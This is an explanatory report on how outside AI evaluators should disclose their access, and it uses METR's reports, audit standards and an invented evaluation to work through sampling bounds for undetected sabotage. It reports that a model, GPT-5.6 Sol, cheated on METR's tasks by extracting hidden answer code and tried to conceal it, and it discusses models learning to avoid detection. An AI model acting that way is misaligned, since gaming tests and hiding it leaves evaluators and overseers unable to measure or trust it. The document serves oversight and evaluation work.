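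A law that requires an audit without specifying what the auditor may see would leave a larger gap. Suppose a state requires every large developer to commission an independent safety audit each year. One company gives its auditor the incident records, the training logs and a free choice of staff to interview. Another provides its published system card and an hour with a manager. Both get an audit report and may be able to claim they complied.

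Brundage and colleagues note that developers now usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If an audit law doesn't mention access, those contracts would still determine what auditors can see. They recommend access in proportion to the audit's scope and to the confidence it is supposed to provide. A legislature could put that into practice by specifying the kinds of records an auditor can demand, letting the auditor choose whom to interview, and requiring the published report to list every request the company refused.

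## Writing and judging the access statement

The European Code lets a company's public summary omit what access its outside evaluators had, so readers mostly have to learn this from the access statement in the evaluators' own report. The statement can be short, but it should let an outside reader work out which conclusions the evidence could support.

### What to put in it

| Item | What to write | What readers can't judge without it |
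|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | The exact checkpoint, and which filters and refusal training it had | Whether the results apply to the product |
| Routes and material | Premises, documents, staff or queries, and what the evaluators saw through each | Whether the evaluators could have noticed the problem at all |
| Time and volume | Dates, usable days, staff hours, limits on queries and computing | How hard the evaluators looked |
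| Source of each fact | Whether the evaluators saw it, heard it from staff or verified it | How far a finding depends on the developer's word |
| Refused requests | What the evaluators asked for and did not get, with the developer's reason | Whether a gap was an oversight or the developer's choice |
| Selection | Who chose the transcripts, documents and interviewees, and how | Whether the evidence is typical |
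| Publication terms | Who reviewed or approved the text, and what they removed | What may be missing from the report |
| Ties | Payment, free credits, investments, and past or prospective jobs | What the evaluators stood to gain or lose |

Evaluators tend to have most of this in their notes. Refused requests are the easiest to forget, because a refusal leaves nothing in the evaluator's files. If a report doesn't mention the developer's incident log, the evaluators may not have thought to ask for it, the developer may not keep one, or the developer may have refused to share it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had this problem when it compared twelve evaluation projects using public documents. When the documents didn't mention something, the researchers could conclude only that nobody had reported it. They also couldn't see the contracts, so they had to judge access and independence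 from outward signs.

Evaluators can keep a dated list of their requests and the developer's answers from the first day. They should also disclose whether the developer could read or delete their notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that giving the developer too much control over notes and records could make an assessment less independent, or at least less believable.

The developer has to agree to this beforehand. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), a letter from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, asks companies to help evaluators be open about their access and the terms of their work, partly by limiting non-disclosure agreements.

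### METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that includes much of what an access statement needs. It opens with a note that METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. METR then lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" (safeguards-off) version, through an API
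- the model's raw chain of thought, also through an API
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the model with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- updated answers to important questions from the questionnaire that METR had used for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

METR says in a footnote that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI's approval review would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

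That footnote is the best part of the statement because it discloses both that OpenAI approved the text and that METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers given only one of these facts might dismiss the report or trust it too much, depending on which they saw. Still, an informal understanding can fail when it is most needed, after an embarrassing finding.

The statement also omits the dates of METR's access, the hours its staff worked and any limit on queries, so readers can't tell whether METR had three days or three weeks. Nor does METR say which safeguards the railfree version lacked or whether OpenAI refused any requests.

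METR's list of what OpenAI provided leaves out two pieces of evidence METR relied on: a set of benchmark scores and information about incidents involving the model. Both may have come with the questionnaire answers, but readers can't tell how many incidents OpenAI knew about or how it decided which ones to share.

These gaps matter more than usual because METR's own measurement didn't work. It tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The model kept cheating. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

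| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. It based this on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who sees the list of models and chains of thought could easily think that it came from METR's direct measurements.

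METR also found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and attempts to conceal it, so METR thought the company would probably notice something worse. This argument is stronger if OpenAI shared every incident it knew about than if it shared ten out of 50. METR says that if a future model misbehaved much less, it might only have learned to avoid detection, and that a traditional test before release couldn't determine whether it had.

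### Describing evidence that readers can't see

For its November 2026 report on Anthropic, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, but it could publish little of what it saw. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Redactions prevented METR from explaining its more detailed estimates.

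Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but it less obviously applies to every figure.

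uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text, includes the redaction summary from the top of the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR added a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

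Other evaluators should copy that table. A row might read: "Training efficiency: we saw monthly figures for 2026 and may say that they improved, but not by how much." This reveals very little, and readers can see which conclusions depend on hidden figures.

Readers should also know whether the hidden evidence was clear. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. It is harder to trust an honest evaluator's reading of 20 ambiguous charts than her report that a document exists, because another honest expert might read the charts differently.

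### Reporting standards

Several guidelines cover parts of the access statement, but none seems to cover all of it. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the most relevant to independence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a version from December 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's eight founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the think tank RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

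Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist, which METR completed for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist is full of loopholes. For example, one question is whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* considers competing interests from the previous 48 months.

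In METR's November assessment, for example, one of the evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR apparently told readers anyway, but another evaluator might not have. He also points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, it partly owns one of the four assessors of OpenAI, its competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but wouldn't rule out the assessment because of it.

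Bak-Coleman thinks the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. That seems too harsh, since published answers at least give critics something to check. But he is right about the standard's loopholes. An evaluator can close most of them by disclosing jobs and consulting from the past four years, any talks about a job, and any investors who compete with the developer. She will still have an incentive to stay on good terms with the developer, which no form can remove.

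STREAM is more useful for describing the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing it, and presented it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mainly to improve how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report that follows it gives the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the prompting methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM.

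Some items on STREAM's checklist would improve almost any evaluation report, such as what result would have disproved the conclusion, any notable disagreements over what the results mean, and how much time was allowed for interpreting them before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including a statement from that body in the report. They call this statement an attestation, but OpenAI uses the word for a statement that the developer gives the evaluator.

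STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can satisfy it. Its checklist also has no questions about refused requests, the choice of interviewees or who approved the text, because it wasn't designed for investigations inside a company.

Government institutes have also published guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. The network completed its first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, *Best Practice*, covers tests that software grades automatically. It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring along the way record each change, the reason for it and its effect on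 the results. This is good advice, because a score that took 40 rounds of adjustment means something different from a score on the first try. But the document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, so it offers little help with a claim such as "this model does not sabotage its users' work".

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion piece by the Canadian AI Safety Institute hosted by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limitations and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

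The institute also lists things that evaluators should withhold, such as hazardous datasets, working jailbreaks, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Suppose six of an evaluator's 50 jailbreak attempts work. She can give the prompts to the developer and a government institute, and tell the public only those numbers and roughly what kind of attempts worked.

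This approach also suits access statements, because an evaluator can usually describe material that she can't publish. For example, she can write "We read 300 transcripts of internal use" without revealing their contents. But the institute's minimum list doesn't include refused requests, so she would have to add those herself.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers who base safety claims on evaluations should publish and justify their assumptions, for example that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. Outside evaluators could do the same in a sentence or two after listing the materials they were given, so that readers know what else the findings depend on. An evaluator who tested a safeguards-off model might write, "We assume that this version differs from the product only in its refusals."

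### A vague statement and a complete one

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented nonprofit, evaluates Marlow-3, a model from an invented developer called Corvane. It could describe its access like this:

> Larkfield independently evaluated Marlow-3. Corvane gave us deep access to the model and internal information, and its staff cooperated throughout. We found no evidence that the model sabotages its users' work.

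All of this could be true, but readers can do almost nothing with it. A complete statement about the same evaluation takes about 200 words:

> Three Larkfield evaluators tested Corvane's Marlow-3 (checkpoint of 14 March) for 410 hours between 16 March and 10 April. Outages left us 17 usable days. We used the release version and a version without refusal training or filters, both through an API capped at 2,000 queries a day. We saw raw chains of thought from both, but no weights, activations or training data. On site, we read 300 transcripts of internal use by an earlier checkpoint. We drew them at random from the 41,200 that Corvane said it logged in February, a total we could not check. In a trial, we recognised 20 of 40 planted examples of sabotage. Corvane chose the four engineers we interviewed. They told us that training never rewarded sabotage, which we could not verify. We verified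 Corvane's refusal rate with 500 new prompts. We requested the incident log and permission to fine-tune, but Corvane refused both, citing privacy and staff time. Corvane checked this report for confidential information and removed one passage, about monitoring, that supports our second finding. It had no right to block publication. Corvane did not pay us, but it supplied $60,000 of computing credits. One of us worked at Corvane until 2024.

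The complete version mentions the former employee and the $60,000 of credits instead of using the word "independent", so readers can decide for themselves whether those ties bother them. It also shows that "deep access" did not include the incident log, where Corvane would probably have recorded any sabotage it knew about. The transcripts came from an earlier checkpoint, so they are only indirect evidence about the model Corvane is going to release.

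### What 300 clean transcripts show

The statement also lets readers work out how much Larkfield's main finding is worth. Suppose that a share *p* of all the transcripts contain sabotage. If the evaluators draw *n* of them at random and recognise every case, the chance that they find none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The usual upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for larger samples. For 300 transcripts, the bound is about 1%. If sabotage occurred in more than 1% of the transcripts, a random sample of 300 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no sabotage.

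A sample of this size would miss a one-in-1,000 behaviour about 74% of the time. As with queries, a sample of about 3,000 is needed for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

Evaluators also have to recognise a case when they see one, and Larkfield recognised only half of its planted examples. If evaluators recognise a share *s* of the cases, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − *sp*)ⁿ, and the upper bound on *p* rises to about 3/(*sn*), which is double the original bound when *s* is one half.

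| Random transcripts, none flagged | Upper bound if reviewers recognise every case | Upper bound if they recognise half | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour (recognising every case) | The same chance (recognising half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 90% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 74% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 37% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5% | 22% |

Larkfield's bound is therefore about 2%, which would still allow for roughly 820 cases of sabotage among the 41,200 transcripts. Because the trial had only 40 examples, the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere between 35% and 65%, which would put the bound between about 1.5% and 3%. The bound could be higher still if real sabotage is subtler than the planted kind.

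None of this arithmetic works if the developer chose the transcripts, because the formula assumes that every transcript had the same chance of selection. A company with 800 bad transcripts could still hand over 300 clean ones, even without meaning to deceive. For example, an engineer might pick short transcripts because they are easier to read, while the sabotage happened on long tasks. A clean set chosen by the developer shows only that those 300 transcripts looked fine, so it supports no upper bound below 100% for the rest. A bad transcript in such a set still shows that the behaviour occurs.

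Filtering before a random draw also limits what the sample can show. Suppose Corvane had first removed a fifth of the transcripts because they contained customer data. Even with perfect reviewers, the 1% bound would apply only to the remaining four-fifths. Every removed transcript could be bad without affecting the sample, so the bound for the whole set would be almost 21%. A statement that 300 transcripts were drawn at random is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the set they came from.

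The transcripts also have to be reasonably independent of each other. If all 300 came from ten projects, and whether sabotage occurred depended on the project, the evaluators would in effect have a sample of ten. If they found no sabotage in any of the ten, the upper bound on the share of projects with sabotage would still be about 26%.

Larkfield could replace "We found no evidence that the model sabotages its users' work" with something like "We found no sabotage in 300 random transcripts from February. Given our recognition rate, the true rate in the logged transcripts was probably below about 2%. This relies on Corvane's account of its logs." That is less comforting, but a customer who runs the model 10,000 times a day can use it, though she would also have to consider whether her use resembles Corvane's. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results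 mean much outside the settings that evaluators tested.

### AI Assurance Levels

Most readers won't do these calculations, and many important findings don't come with a sample size. Brundage and colleagues propose a simpler signal, four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). An audit's level depends on what the auditors could access and how much they had to take on trust.

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best practice that existed in January 2026. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak about a particular system.
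- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** continues in the same direction, with auditors taking less for granted and examining more of the company's systems and processes.
- **AAL-4** is the level at which auditors can rule out deception by the company that would materially affect their findings.

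Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Larkfield's evaluation would probably be AAL-1. Larkfield read internal transcripts, but it relied on Corvane to say how many there were and to choose which engineers it interviewed. To get closer to AAL-2, it could count the logs itself, pick its own interviewees and read the incident records. Reaching AAL-4 would be far harder. Larkfield would have to establish, for example, that Corvane had no second group of servers running the model without logs, which an auditor can't do by reading documents that Corvane supplies.

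METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol also looks closest to AAL-1, since its conclusions relied on scores and incidents that came from OpenAI. METR's November work at Anthropic seems nearer to AAL-2 because it used internal data and interviews, though it addressed only a few questions about the pace of research and wasn't an audit of the whole company. These placements are guesses, as neither report was designed to fit the scale.

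The scale is useful because it shows how much a finding depends on trusting the developer, which the black-box and white-box labels don't. But a single level can hide large differences between findings. Larkfield checked the refusal rate itself but took the claim about training entirely on trust, so giving both the same level would be misleading. Companies would also have an incentive to advertise the level and leave out the explanation. An assurance level should therefore come with the access statement, and preferably with a note on any finding that deserves more or less confidence than the rest.

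Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings remain valid, and want the findings to expire when those conditions change. Larkfield's 2% bound applies to an earlier checkpoint that Corvane's own staff used in February. If Corvane changes the training or gives the model new permissions in May, Larkfield's report will still be on its website, and readers will need the checkpoint and dates in the access statement to see that the report is out of date.
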